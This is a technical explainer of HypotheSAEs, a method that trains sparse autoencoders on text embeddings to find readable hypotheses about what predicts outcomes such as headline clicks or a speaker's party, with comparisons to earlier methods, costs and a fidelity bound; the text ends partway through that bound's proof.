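# Generating hypotheses about what predicts an outcome from sparse autoencoder latents

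## The task, the earlier methods and sparse autoencoders

Hypothesis generation from text is the search for properties of texts, stated in ordinary words, that go with higher or lower values of an outcome. The texts and outcomes might be restaurant reviews and their star ratings, speeches in Congress and the speaker's party, or clinical notes and a later diagnosis. For a long time researchers did this by reading, guessing and counting words. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called HypotheSAEs, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds a numerical representation of a text from a few active units out of many. The method selects the units that predict the outcome, uses a language model to describe each one in words, and tests the descriptions on texts not used in the search.

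### Headlines and clicks

The recurring example in this literature is Upworthy, an American media site that tested several headlines for each article on its visitors before choosing one. Editors wrote a few "packages", each a headline with an image, and the site showed each visitor one at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, published the records from January 2013 to April 2015, covering 32,487 experiments, 150,817 packages, about 538 million showings and 8.2 million clicks. The outcome for a package is its click rate, clicks divided by showings, which is about 1.5% over the whole archive.

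The question is which describable properties of a headline go with more clicks. Movva and colleagues turned the archive into pairs of headlines for the same article. The outcome is which headline in each pair had the higher click rate. Without pairing, a method would mostly learn that some stories are more popular than others. Their method's hypotheses included that headlines do better when they mention being surprised or shocked, and worse when they ask the reader a direct question.

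The input is a set of texts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with outcomes $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and the output is a short list of descriptions, such as "mentions being surprised". Each description must be clear enough that a person or a language model can judge, yes or no, whether any given text matches it. This judgement is called an annotation. The hypothesis is that matching texts have higher (or lower) outcomes than the rest, and it gains some support only if it holds on a held-out set of texts that were not used in the search.

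Upworthy's random assignment makes this data unusually good, with two reservations. First, the site randomised whole packages, and the editors probably changed several things at once between them. If the surprised headline wins, it did beat its rival, but the surprise may not be the reason. Second, the randomisation seems to have failed for a while. *Author Correction* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 7,004 of the experiments, or 22%, may not have been properly randomised, probably because a web cache served one package at a time between June 2013 and January 2014. In those months a headline could have won because of who happened to be on the site during its turn. The correction advises researchers to drop the period from any causal analysis.

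### Why an accurate model is not a hypothesis

A model can predict an outcome without explaining it, as work on fake hotel reviews shows. One well-known dataset contains 800 genuine and 800 invented reviews of Chicago hotels, and people who try to tell them apart do about as well as chance. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on 1,000 of these reviews, and it correctly classified 91% of unseen ones. The wording of the two kinds must therefore differ, but the model outputs only a label for each review. What it learned is spread across its numerical weights, not written as a statement that a psychologist could dispute or test. Some of what it learned was also specific to the sample. The accuracy of a version trained on 200 reviews fell from 84% to 73% on reviews of hotels in four cities, taken from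 other websites.

Two measures of predictive success are common. For a yes-or-no outcome, AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For a graded outcome such as stars, R-squared is the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, so always predicting the average scores 0. A model can score high on either measure even if nobody can say what it bases its predictions on.

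Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, objected to classifiers for different reasons. A senator's party is on record, so nobody needs to infer it from the senator's words. A classifier also predicts party from word choice, which does not shape party but is plausibly shaped by it. They also noted that when researchers in one study listed the words their classifier relied on, the most Republican word was "meth".

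"Explaining" an outcome here means only saying in words what goes with it, and a readable statement can still mislead. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which predicts Republican speakers in a set of congressional speeches. The phrase actually tracks whichever party holds the majority, and the association reverses in other sessions.

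### What came before

The oldest approach counts words and word pairs in two groups of texts and lists those whose use differs most. Monroe and colleagues showed its failures on Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Raw counts favour whichever side talks more, so "the", "of" and "and" came out as Republican words. Dividing by each party's total revealed some meaningful contrasts, with Republicans speaking of babies and Democrats of women. But "to" still dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one, because chance differences in proportions are largest for the most common words. Deleting common words by hand works poorly because it removes "her", which surely matters in a debate on abortion, and moves "Senate" up the list. Their own remedy was statistical shrinkage, which pulls a word's estimated difference towards zero unless the data strongly support it. Gentzkow,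 Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High‐Dimensional Choices*, found a related problem in measuring how differently two parties speak overall. When there are very many possible phrases, standard measures are severely biased in finite samples, because many phrases appear on only one side by chance.

Better statistics do not fix the other weakness, which is that a word alone does not show what the writer or speaker is saying. An earlier study of the hotel reviews linked the word "future" to fake reviews, while one hypothesis from Zhou and colleagues linked mentions of "past experiences or future travel plans" to genuine ones. Both could be right, since "future" also appears in "never going to stay at the hotel in the future". Similarly, Movva and colleagues point out that "oil companies" marks Democratic speakers in a published word list, but the list does not show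 whether those speakers were attacking or defending the companies.

Topic models sort texts by subject instead. The classical ones treat a document as a bag of words drawn from a mixture of topics, each topic being a list of words with weights, and the lists can be baffling. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Datasets in Words*, ran one on requests to a chatbot and got a topic headed "ar prompt description detailed", which turned out, once they had read the underlying texts, to be people asking for help with prompts for an image generator. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, took a different route. BERTopic converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers by which a language model represents a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compresses those lists to fewer dimensions, groups nearby documents into clusters, and only then looks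 for words to characterise each cluster $c$. The weight of a word $t$ is

$$W_{t,c} = tf_{t,c} \cdot \log\left(1 + \frac{A}{tf_t}\right),$$

where $tf_{t,c}$ is the word's count in the cluster, $tf_t$ its count in all clusters together, and $A$ the average number of words per cluster. Words that are frequent here and rare elsewhere rise to the top.

BERTopic doesn't use an outcome, so getting hypotheses from it takes two more steps. Movva and colleagues first ran a lasso on the topics, a regression that penalizes the total absolute size of its coefficients and so sets the coefficients of weak predictors to exactly zero. Tuning the penalty makes it possible to keep a chosen number of topics, such as twenty. A language model then named each remaining topic from sample documents and top words. Grootendorst acknowledges that BERTopic assumes each document contains a single topic, and that the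 words chosen to represent a topic may be near-synonyms that add little. The single-topic assumption seems more damaging for this task. For example, a headline about a cat that ends in a question will probably be grouped with other cat headlines, and there is no separate cluster for the question, which may be what affected clicks.

Zhong and colleagues use the outcome to guide the search from the start. Their method, NLParam, looks for a small number $K$ of descriptions whose yes-or-no annotations, fed into a simple model such as a logistic regression, best account for the outcome. Gradient-based training can't adjust phrases directly, so the method temporarily replaces each description with a direction in embedding space, a list of trainable weights that turns the embedding of any text into a single number. The result is a network with a bottleneck, a layer of $K$ units through which everything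 it uses to predict the outcome must pass. To turn a unit back into words, a language model sees texts sorted by that unit's score and proposes phrases for what the high-scoring texts have in common. The method keeps the phrases whose annotations correlate best with the score. It then finds the description that contributes least to the fit, retrains that unit, and has the language model describe it again. In the published experiments, it repeats this process ten times.

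Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow, because a language model has to annotate many texts for every candidate phrase, and that the descriptions are sometimes redundant. Movva and colleagues add a more basic objection, that individual units of a neural network are often hard to interpret. Training a unit to predict clicks does not require it to correspond to anything nameable. A unit that responds a bit to surprise, a bit to videos and a bit to celebrities may predict very well, but the phrase the language model produces for it will fit badly.

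The last family drops the numerical model and asks a language model outright. This is brainstorming: the model reads example texts with their outcomes and proposes hypotheses. HypoGeniC, the method of Zhou and colleagues, adds a way to weed and replenish the proposals. It borrows from the multi-armed bandit, the problem of a gambler who must divide plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. After an initial round of proposals, the method goes through the training examples one at a time. The language model predicts each outcome using one hypothesis at a time, for the few hypotheses that currently have the highest reward, and the rewards then change according to

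$$r_i = \text{accuracy}_i + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{|S_i|}},$$

where $t$ counts the examples seen so far, $|S_i|$ is the number of examples on which hypothesis $i$ has had a trial, and $\alpha$ sets how much benefit of the doubt to give. The second term is large for hypotheses with few trials, so a newcomer gets a chance before an early winner crowds it out. Examples that too many hypotheses get wrong go into a separate bank. Once the bank holds ten, the language model reads them and writes new hypotheses to cover the gap.

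On an artificial task in which customers always buy shoes the colour of their shirt, every model that Zhou and colleagues tried found the rule. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods with four language models. On its harder artificial tasks, the best combinations of method and model recovered only 38.8% of the hypotheses built into the data. One reason is that such methods read little of the data. The HypoGeniC experiments used 200 training examples and language models from 2023. Current models can take in far more text at once and reason about it better, so both figures may understate what brainstorming can do today. The cost of checking still grows with the data, since every candidate must be judged on every training example. Movva and colleagues put the cost of running either HypoGeniC or NLParam on 200,000 restaurant reviews at more than $500.

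Sengupta and colleagues instead criticize brainstorming methods for checking proposals only by predictive success, which lets through spurious ones like the "unanimous consent" rule. In their own system, ExperiGen, one language model proposes hypotheses, and a second plans and runs a statistical test of each, including controls for background variables, and sends the results back for revision. This improves the checking, but the candidates still depend on what a language model treats as plausible. Sengupta and colleagues themselves describe a proposal as a draw from beliefs the model acquired in training. A predictor that nobody would think of is therefore unlikely to be proposed, though feedback from earlier tests can widen the range of candidates.

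### Embeddings and sparse autoencoders

The embedding model that Movva and colleagues used turns any text into 1,536 numbers. A plain regression on those numbers can predict outcomes well, but the individual numbers are hard to interpret. As O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, an embedding has to encode far more concepts than it has dimensions, so it spreads each concept over many dimensions and uses each dimension for many concepts. Number 412, for example, might rise for headlines about courtrooms, for sarcasm and for Portuguese. If it had a large regression coefficient, a social scientist couldn't tell which of these predicted the outcome.

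An autoencoder is a network that converts a list of numbers into an intermediate list and is trained to rebuild the original from it as closely as possible. In the classic design, the intermediate list is much shorter than the input, which forces the network to compress. In a sparse autoencoder, the intermediate list may be longer than the input, with thousands of entries, but only a few can be nonzero for any one text. A common way to enforce this is to keep the $k$ largest entries and set the rest to zero. Each entry is called a latent, and its value for a given text is its activation. The decoder assigns each latent a fixed direction in embedding space. It rebuilds the text's embedding by adding these directions, each scaled by its latent's activation, plus a constant.

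Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the usual reason to expect a latent to match a concept that people can name, which is that a dataset covers many concepts but each text contains only a few. Suppose the network can use sixteen latents per text. If one latent stood for both courtrooms and sarcasm, it would misrepresent any text that contained only one of them, and the network would have to use another of its sixteen latents to correct the error. Latents that match concepts which occur independently waste less of that limit. This is an intuition rather than a guarantee, but experience supports it. Early sparse autoencoders trained on images had latents that responded to edges, and researchers later found latents for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers in sparse autoencoders trained on the internal activations of language models.

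Those language-model autoencoders mostly worked on representations of single tokens (words or word fragments), but an outcome such as clicks is measured for a whole headline. O'Neill and colleagues applied the technique to embeddings of whole texts, in what they call one of the first applications of the kind, and HypotheSAEs builds directly on their work. They trained sparse autoencoders on about 272,000 abstracts in astrophysics and 153,000 in computer science. Some latents responded to broad or narrow scientific subjects, and others to the manner of writing, such as humor or criticism of a theory. For each latent, one language model wrote a description after reading the five abstracts that activated it most and some that did not activate it. Using only that description, another model rated its confidence that the latent would be active on further abstracts. Most latents had a description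 that worked, though the fit was a good deal looser in computer science. The median correlation between the second model's confidence and the latent's actual activation was between 0.85 and 0.98 for astrophysics, depending on the size of the network, and between 0.65 and 0.71 for computer science.

In larger networks, a latent for a broad subject tends to split into several for its subtopics. Correlations fell as O'Neill and colleagues increased the number of latents, perhaps because finer distinctions are harder to put into words. There is no single correct list of the concepts in a body of text, and whoever sets the network's size chooses how fine the list will be.

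A description's fidelity is how well it agrees with its latent, and it is often given as precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of texts matching the description that also activate the latent. Recall is the share of texts activating the latent that also match the description. If a latent is active on 100 headlines and the description "mentions being surprised" fits 80 headlines, 60 of which activate the latent, precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and recall is 60/100, or 0.6. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, here 0.67. It is low if either precision or recall is low, so a description that is far too broad or far too narrow gets a low F1. The same three measures apply whenever one yes-or-no judgement should match another, such as when a recovered topic should match a planted one.

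A sparse autoencoder trained on news headlines yields latents for protest and dissent, how-to instructions, economic inequality, Hollywood, climate change and cats. One trained on congressional speeches yields latents for postal reform and for people named Katie or Kathryn. This training does not use the outcome, and most of the latents will be unrelated to clicks or party. In NLParam, by contrast, units exist only because they help predict the outcome, and in brainstorming, a language model has to think of a concept before anyone can test it. Unlike in BERTopic, a text can activate several latents at once, such as those for a cat and a question in the same headline. Peng and colleagues note that a reconstruction carries strictly less information than the original embedding, so a regression on the latents should not be expected to beat one on the embedding.

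## The pipeline, step by step

Movva and colleagues accept that loss of information to get latents that a language model can describe. The example for every step of their method will be a latent that responds to surprise in the Upworthy headlines.

### Preparing the texts

A useful first step is to check whether the embeddings predict the outcome at all. In *HypotheSAEs*, the documentation of their public code, Movva, Peng and colleagues recommend fitting a ridge regression on the embeddings, which shrinks all coefficients towards zero without removing any. If the regression predicts nothing on held-out texts, the latents probably won't either, but a weak signal is enough to continue.

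For the headlines, Movva and colleagues dropped about 28,000 rows from the months when randomisation was doubtful, which left 122,565 headlines. In each of the 14,128 experiments that still had at least two headlines, they kept those with the highest and lowest click rates. They randomly labelled the two headlines A and B, and set the outcome to 1 if A had the higher click rate and 0 if B did. Taking the extremes gives the widest gap in click rates, but part of that gap is due to chance, because picking the highest of several noisy rates favours headlines that got lucky.

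Movva and colleagues used 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for validation (tuning the settings) and 4,400 as the held-out set. Upworthy sometimes reused a headline in several experiments, so splitting by experiment would have put the same headline in both training and testing. The researchers made sure that no headline appeared in both.

Many congressional speeches are long, so Movva and colleagues cut them into chunks of ten sentences, took at most five chunks per speech, and kept all chunks of a speech in the same split. The held-out set has only one chunk per speech, so a few long speeches can't dominate the test. This gave 114,000 chunks for training, 16,000 for validation and 12,000 for testing. For the Yelp restaurant reviews, they used 200,000 for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing.

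OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small then turned each text, such as the headline "I Was Surprised At The Largest Buyer Of Elections In My State", into a list of 1,536 numbers.

### Training the autoencoder

Let $e$ be the embedding of one text, a vector of length $D = 1536$, and let $M$ be the number of latents. The encoder computes the activations $z$, a vector of length $M$, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding as $\hat{e}$:

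$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder first subtracts $b_{pre}$, a kind of average embedding, from the text's embedding, leaving the text's difference from a typical one. Each row of the matrix $W_{enc}$ belongs to one latent. The latent's score is the dot product of its row with this difference, plus its entry in $b_{enc}$. The score is high if the text differs from the average in that latent's direction. TopK then keeps only the $k$ highest scores, and ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero, so a text has at most $k$ active latents. The columns of $W_{dec}$ are the latents' directions in embedding space.

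Training adjusts the matrices and the constants to reduce the squared reconstruction error,

$$L = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2,$$

averaged over the texts. Clicks appear nowhere in this. For the headlines, Movva and colleagues trained on about 14,000 individual headlines and ignored the pairing at this stage. If a latent for surprise emerges, it is because surprise is a common enough way for Upworthy headlines to differ that giving it a direction of its own reduces the error.

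Several details make training more reliable. The constants $b_{pre}$ and $b_{dec}$ are the same vector, which starts at the geometric median of the training embeddings, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The decoder starts as the transpose of the encoder. Each decoder direction has length one. Otherwise, the network could double a direction and halve its activation without changing the output, so activations would have no fixed scale. Training uses batches of 512 texts and a learning rate of 0.0005, caps the size of each gradient at 1, and runs for up to 200 passes through the data, stopping early if the error on validation texts goes five passes without falling.

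TopK has an awkward side effect. A latent that never ranks among the top $k$ has no influence on the reconstruction, so training has no reason to change its weights, and it may stay useless for good. Movva and colleagues count a latent as dead if no text has activated it for 256 consecutive training steps. With 14,000 headlines in batches of 512, that is a little over nine passes through the data. To revive dead latents they add a second, auxiliary loss:

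$$L_{aux} = \lVert W_{dec}\,z^{aux} - (e - \hat{e}) \rVert_2^2,$$

where $z^{aux}$ holds the activations of the $2k$ dead latents with the highest scores for this text, and zeros elsewhere. The term in brackets is what the active latents failed to reconstruct. The dead latents are therefore trained to fill in whatever is still missing, and one that gets good at this can start to win a place in the top $k$. The full loss is $L + \tfrac{1}{32}L_{aux}$, so the main reconstruction still dominates.

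### How fine the concepts are

The researcher sets $M$, the number of concepts the network can learn across the dataset, and $k$, the number it can use for any one text. Movva and colleagues give an example using restaurant reviews. A network with $(M, k) = (16, 4)$ might have a single latent for mentions of price. With $(32, 4)$, it might have one latent for high prices and another for low ones. With $(32, 8)$, it can also use a latent for something minor, such as the number of exclamation marks. Raising either number gives finer concepts but risks latents that duplicate each other or that nobody can interpret.

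They tried powers of two for both settings. For each combination, they fitted a lasso limited to as many latents as the number of hypotheses they wanted, and they kept the combination that best predicted the validation outcomes. The outcome therefore somewhat influences the latents, through the choice of settings. They chose (1024, 32) for Yelp and (4096, 32) for Congress.

For the headlines, they trained two autoencoders, (256, 8) and (32, 4), and pooled their latents, which gave 288 candidates. A single large network may split a broad concept into its special cases and leave no latent for the broad one. With two sizes, the lasso can select whichever level predicts better. Using both sizes improved validation AUC on the headlines.

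The ratio $k/M$ limits how common a latent can be on average. In the larger headline network, 8 of 256 latents are active per text, so the average latent is active on at most about 3% of headlines, or about 440 of the 14,000. In the Congress network the limit is under 1%, which is workable only because there are so many more texts. The documentation suggests rough settings for $(M, k)$ of (64, 4) for about 1,000 texts, (256, 8) for 10,000 and (1024, 8) for 100,000. It also advises choosing $k$ by the length and complexity of the texts, not by their number.

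Choosing $k$ by predictive success may not give the cleanest concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in *Sparse but Wrong* that if too few latents are allowed to be active, a sparse autoencoder merges concepts that tend to occur together, because this lowers the reconstruction error. If too many are allowed, it mixes concepts in other ways. They studied autoencoders trained on the internal activations of language models, and text embeddings may behave differently. But if the same happens here, setting $k$ too low could merge surprise and video into one latent if Upworthy's surprising headlines often promised a video. That latent might still predict clicks well, in which case the validation AUC wouldn't reveal the problem.

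These networks are small. With 256 latents, the encoder and decoder together have about 790,000 weights. Autoencoders for large language models have had more than ten million latents, but those are meant to cover language in general. A few hundred or a few thousand latents can cover what varies within one dataset.

A researcher can also skip the training and use an autoencoder that someone else trained on an outside corpus, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does. The candidate concepts are then fixed before the researcher looks at the data, which makes later statistical tests simpler to justify. But distinctions peculiar to the dataset, such as the stock phrases of Upworthy headlines, may not have their own latents.

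### Selecting latents that predict the outcome

After training, one pass through the encoder gives the activation of every latent on every text. For $N$ texts this is a matrix $Z$ with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. For a graded outcome such as stars, the lasso finds the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the prediction error and the second is the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. For a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic regression loss replaces the squared error.

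Movva and colleagues wanted 20 hypotheses per dataset, so they used binary search to find a $\lambda$ that left exactly 20 nonzero coefficients. Each step halves the range of values left to search. If a trial value leaves 35 latents, the penalty is too weak and the search moves to higher values, and if it leaves 12, the search moves lower.

Headline pairs need an adjustment, because the outcome belongs to the pair. Movva and colleagues computed activations for the A headlines and the B headlines separately and ran the lasso on the difference,

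$$\Delta Z = Z^{A} - Z^{B}.$$

If headline A activates the surprise latent at 1.4 and headline B doesn't activate it, the entry for that pair is 1.4. If the headlines swap places, the entry is −1.4. If both activate the latent equally, the entry is zero and the pair provides no evidence about whether surprise predicts clicks. Much of the article's subject matter cancels in the same way because both headlines are for the same story. Surprise gets a positive coefficient if the headline with the higher surprise activation tends to get more clicks.

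Ranking latents by their correlation with the outcome and taking the top 20 would be simpler than using a lasso, but it could select more redundant latents. If five latents respond to slightly different kinds of surprise, all five could be in the top 20, leaving less room for others. In a lasso, once one of the five is in the model, the others can reduce the error only a little further, so the penalty tends to set their coefficients to zero. This doesn't remove all redundancy, and the final list for the headlines still contained two hypotheses about surprise.

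*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) points out that any statistical model could replace the lasso, including one that adjusts for background variables.

This stage uses no language model. The lasso compares thousands of candidate latents using already computed values, and only the 20 it selects need descriptions.

### Putting a latent into words

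So far the surprise latent is only a column number with a positive coefficient. To describe it, Movva and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-4o ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, each cut off at 256 words. They prompted GPT-4o to name a concrete feature that is present in the first group and absent from the second. The feature should be as specific as possible while still applying to every text in the first group. For example, if those texts all mention either golden or Labrador retrievers, the answer should be "mentions retriever dogs", since "mentions dogs" is too broad and "mentions Golden retrievers" is too narrow.

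One strongly activating headline ends "What They Found Was A Big Surprise", and another is about a little girl who "Stunned People From Around The World". One weakly activating headline is "The Cable Package You Chose To Use Might All Be An Elaborate Illusion". The description was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

The weakly activating texts are there as hard negatives, examples that resemble the positive ones but should not count. Suppose the contrast group contained ten random headlines instead, about school budgets, recycling and so on. Then "uses dramatic language" or "hints at a hidden truth" would separate the groups well enough, and the language model would have no reason to be more precise. The headline about the cable package rules out both. It is dramatic and it hints at a hidden truth, but nobody in it is surprised. (The prompt actually tells the language model that the negative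 texts do not activate the latent, which is a simplification.)

The description also becomes broader when the strong examples come from further down the ranking. By default, Movva and colleagues drew them at random from the top tenth of texts with a positive activation, and the weak ones from the bottom tenth. On a smaller dataset of Wikipedia articles, the top tenth gave descriptions that were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for a latent that responded to European leaders in general, because the highest activations tend to come from one special case. They widened the range to the top fifth for Wikipedia and the headlines, and to the top half for a dataset of congressional bills. They acknowledge that this is a judgement call, because what counts as too specific depends on what the researcher wants to know.

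The language model's answer varies with the examples it gets and with randomness in its output. Movva and colleagues therefore generated three candidate descriptions per latent, each from a fresh sample, and kept the one with the highest fidelity, measured by F1. They used a cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, to label whether each of 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts matched the candidate. Suppose "mentions being surprised or shocked" matches 80 of the strong texts and 10 of the weak ones. Precision is 80/90, recall is 80/100, and F1 is 0.84. A vaguer candidate such as "has an emotional tone" might match 95 of the strong texts but also 70 of the weak ones, which would give it higher recall but an F1 of only 0.72.

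Most earlier work checks descriptions token by token. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) outlines the typical method, in which a language model receives only the description and predicts on which tokens of a text the latent will be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A yes-or-no judgement of the whole text is cruder, but the final hypothesis will require the same kind of judgement.

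The fidelity score, F1, doesn't penalize a description for also fitting texts where the latent is inactive, because all 200 scored texts activate the latent at least a little. This matters because the average latent in the larger headline network is inactive on at least 97% of headlines. The held-out test would still partly reveal the problem later, since it covers all kinds of texts.

Movva and colleagues compared this procedure with alternatives on 100 latents from the Yelp data:

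| Change to the procedure | Effect on mean F1 |
|---|---|
| One candidate description instead of three | −0.04 |
| Five candidates instead of three | +0.01 |
| 10 example texts in the prompt instead of 20 | −0.03 |
| 50 example texts instead of 20 | none |
| One list sorted by activation, with the numbers shown | −0.06 |
| Asking the model to reason step by step first | −0.03, not significant |
| The very highest-activating texts against random ones | not significant |

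The last of these gave narrower descriptions, with higher precision and lower recall. It changed both groups of examples, so it does not isolate the effect of the hard negatives. The result for step-by-step reasoning is the most likely to be out of date, because GPT-4o was not trained to reason at length. Movva and colleagues expected that newer models might do better.

Choosing the most faithful of three descriptions makes sense only if a faithful description keeps the latent's ability to predict the outcome. Movva and colleagues prove that it does, within limits.

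### Testing the hypotheses on held-out texts

In the final test, GPT-4o-mini reads each held-out text with each description and answers yes or no, with a one-sentence justification. The prompt includes seven worked examples and tells the model to answer no when it is uncertain, so the annotations probably miss some borderline matches. The answers form a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each text and a column for each of the 20 hypotheses. Because this test uses the descriptions without the autoencoder, a hypothesis will fail if its latent predicted clicks but its description doesn't capture why.

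Fresh texts are essential because the lasso chose the best 20 of 288 latents. Some of those 20 will have looked predictive on the training pairs by luck, and we can't use the same pairs to tell which.

Movva and colleagues then fit one regression with all 20 hypotheses in it. With $a_j$ equal to 1 if the text matches description $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, the model for a yes-or-no outcome is

$$\log\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 a_1 + \dots + \beta_{20}a_{20}.$$

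For star ratings, it is an ordinary linear regression on the same annotations. For headline pairs, the natural input is the difference between the two headlines' annotations, as in the selection step.

A hypothesis counts as significant if its coefficient differs from zero with a p-value below 0.0025. The usual threshold of 0.05 would be too lenient for 20 tests. If none of the hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass at 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less.

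Because the regression is joint, each coefficient measures what a hypothesis adds once the other 19 are in the model. If two descriptions fit nearly the same texts, the regression splits the effect between them, and possibly neither will pass. Movva and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to count distinct findings, not rewordings of one. As a result, a hypothesis can fail even if it is related to the outcome, or pass even if it predicts little by itself. In the speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" passed with a separation score of only 0.01, on a scale where Democrats are 0 and Republicans 1. It hardly distinguishes the parties by itself, and became informative only after the regression accounted for the other hypotheses.

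The surprise hypothesis passed with the final wording "includes a reference to being surprised, shocked, or unprepared". Its separation score was 0.16, on a scale where losing the pair is 0 and winning it is 1. Used alone, it picks the winning headline only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.56). The related hypothesis "mentions a surprising or unexpected action or outcome" also passed, with a separation score of 0.13, so the two apparently capture somewhat different things. The first is about somebody's surprise, while the second is about a surprising event.

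### What it costs

Movva and colleagues timed all the methods on the congressional speeches and calculated their costs using OpenAI's January 2025 prices. The times include training the autoencoder on a single graphics card.

| Method | Training texts | Minutes | GPT-4o-mini tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 114,000 | 18.1 | 7.2 | $1.29 |
| HypotheSAEs without the fidelity check | 114,000 | 7.9 | 0.0 | $0.15 |
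| BERTopic | 114,000 | 3.0 | 0.0 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 20,000 | 575.4 | 72 | $11.02 |
| NLParam | 20,000 | 904.9 | 414 | $69.92 |

The gap comes from how often each method calls a language model. HypotheSAEs generates three descriptions for each of 20 latents and scores each description with 200 annotations, for 12,000 annotations in all. That total depends on how many hypotheses the researcher wants, not on the number of texts. For NLParam and HypoGeniC, annotations grow with the number of hypotheses multiplied by the number of texts, which is why Movva and colleagues limited both to 20,000 speech chunks. If its cost rose in proportion, NLParam would have cost about $400 on all 114,000 chunks. HypotheSAEs' embedding cost does grow with the number of texts, but it is only about five cents for 20,000 reviews.

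Most of the $1.29 pays for the fidelity check. When Movva and colleagues skipped the check and used the first description for each latent, 14 of the 20 hypotheses on the Congress dataset were significant instead of 15, and the AUC stayed at 0.70. They tried this on only one dataset, but the result suggests that someone with little money could skip the check.

The table covers the search for hypotheses but not the held-out test, which is why it lists almost no GPT-4o-mini tokens for the version without the fidelity check. Testing 20 hypotheses on 12,000 speech chunks takes 240,000 annotations. In an earlier version of the documentation, Movva and colleagues priced 40,000 annotations of restaurant reviews at $3.50. At that rate, the test on Congress would cost about $21. Any method with 20 hypotheses needs the same test, so the full bill would be roughly $22 for HypotheSAEs, $32 for HypoGeniC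 and $91 for NLParam. The saving in time is still large. The saving in money over HypoGeniC is much smaller than it appears from the table, though it would grow with more training data.

### The public code since 2025

With its default settings, the code runs a somewhat different procedure from the one in the conference paper. The table compares the paper with the documentation as of May 2026.

| Setting | Conference paper | Code defaults |
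|---|---|---|
| Model that writes descriptions | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Model that annotates texts | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
| Selection of latents | lasso | correlation or separation score |
| Strong examples | random draw from the top 10% to 50% | the ten highest |
| Contrast examples | weakly activating texts | texts with zero activation |
| Candidate descriptions per latent | 3 | 1 |
| Texts for scoring a description | 200 | 100 |
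| Significance level before correction | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Only the default models are new; the other defaults were already in the earlier documentation. Movva and colleagues call correlation the default selection method in one place and the separation score in another, so it is safer to set the method explicitly. The separation score here compares the average outcome of the texts that activate a latent most with that of texts that don't activate it at all. It favours large effects even if they are rare, while correlation also favours latents that are active on many texts. Both score one latent at a time, so neither protects against near-duplicates as the lasso does.

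With 20 hypotheses, the looser default significance level gives a threshold of 0.005, twice the paper's, so a count of significant hypotheses from the default settings is not comparable with the published counts. The default examples also tend to give narrower descriptions, and the documentation suggests sampling from the top tenth or fifth if that becomes a problem. The documentation's cost estimates match those for the older models to the cent and were probably carried over without new measurements.

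The newer code offers two other ways to train the autoencoder. The Matryoshka option trains the network to rebuild each embedding from nested sets of latents, for example the first 64, the first 256, and all 1,024. Because the first 64 are also trained to rebuild the embedding without the rest, they tend to learn broad concepts, and the later ones add detail. A single Matryoshka autoencoder could replace the pair that Movva and colleagues used for the headlines. Batch TopK applies the limit of $k$ active latents on average over a batch of texts instead of to each text, so a five-word headline can use fewer latents than a complicated one. The published results use neither option, and Movva and colleagues say they have not thoroughly tested the Matryoshka version.

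## When a description predicts as well as its latent

The lasso selects latents, but the pipeline outputs phrases describing them, and a phrase can fit its latent badly. Suppose a latent separates winning headlines from losing ones, and the language model describes it as "has an emotional tone". The hypothesis about emotional tone could be useless for predicting which headlines win, even though the latent predicts it well. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose this way and measured the loss on real data.

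### The bound and its proof

Their result, Proposition 3.1, treats both the latent and the description as yes-or-no. Let $Z$ be 1 if the latent's activation on a text exceeds some threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the text matches the description, and let $Y$ be the outcome, which must lie between 0 and 1. The proposition uses the size of the separation score and ignores its sign:

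$$S(Z) = \big|\,E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the description. The two scores can then differ by at most $\delta$:

$$\big|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)\big| \le \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision}, \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\}}.$$

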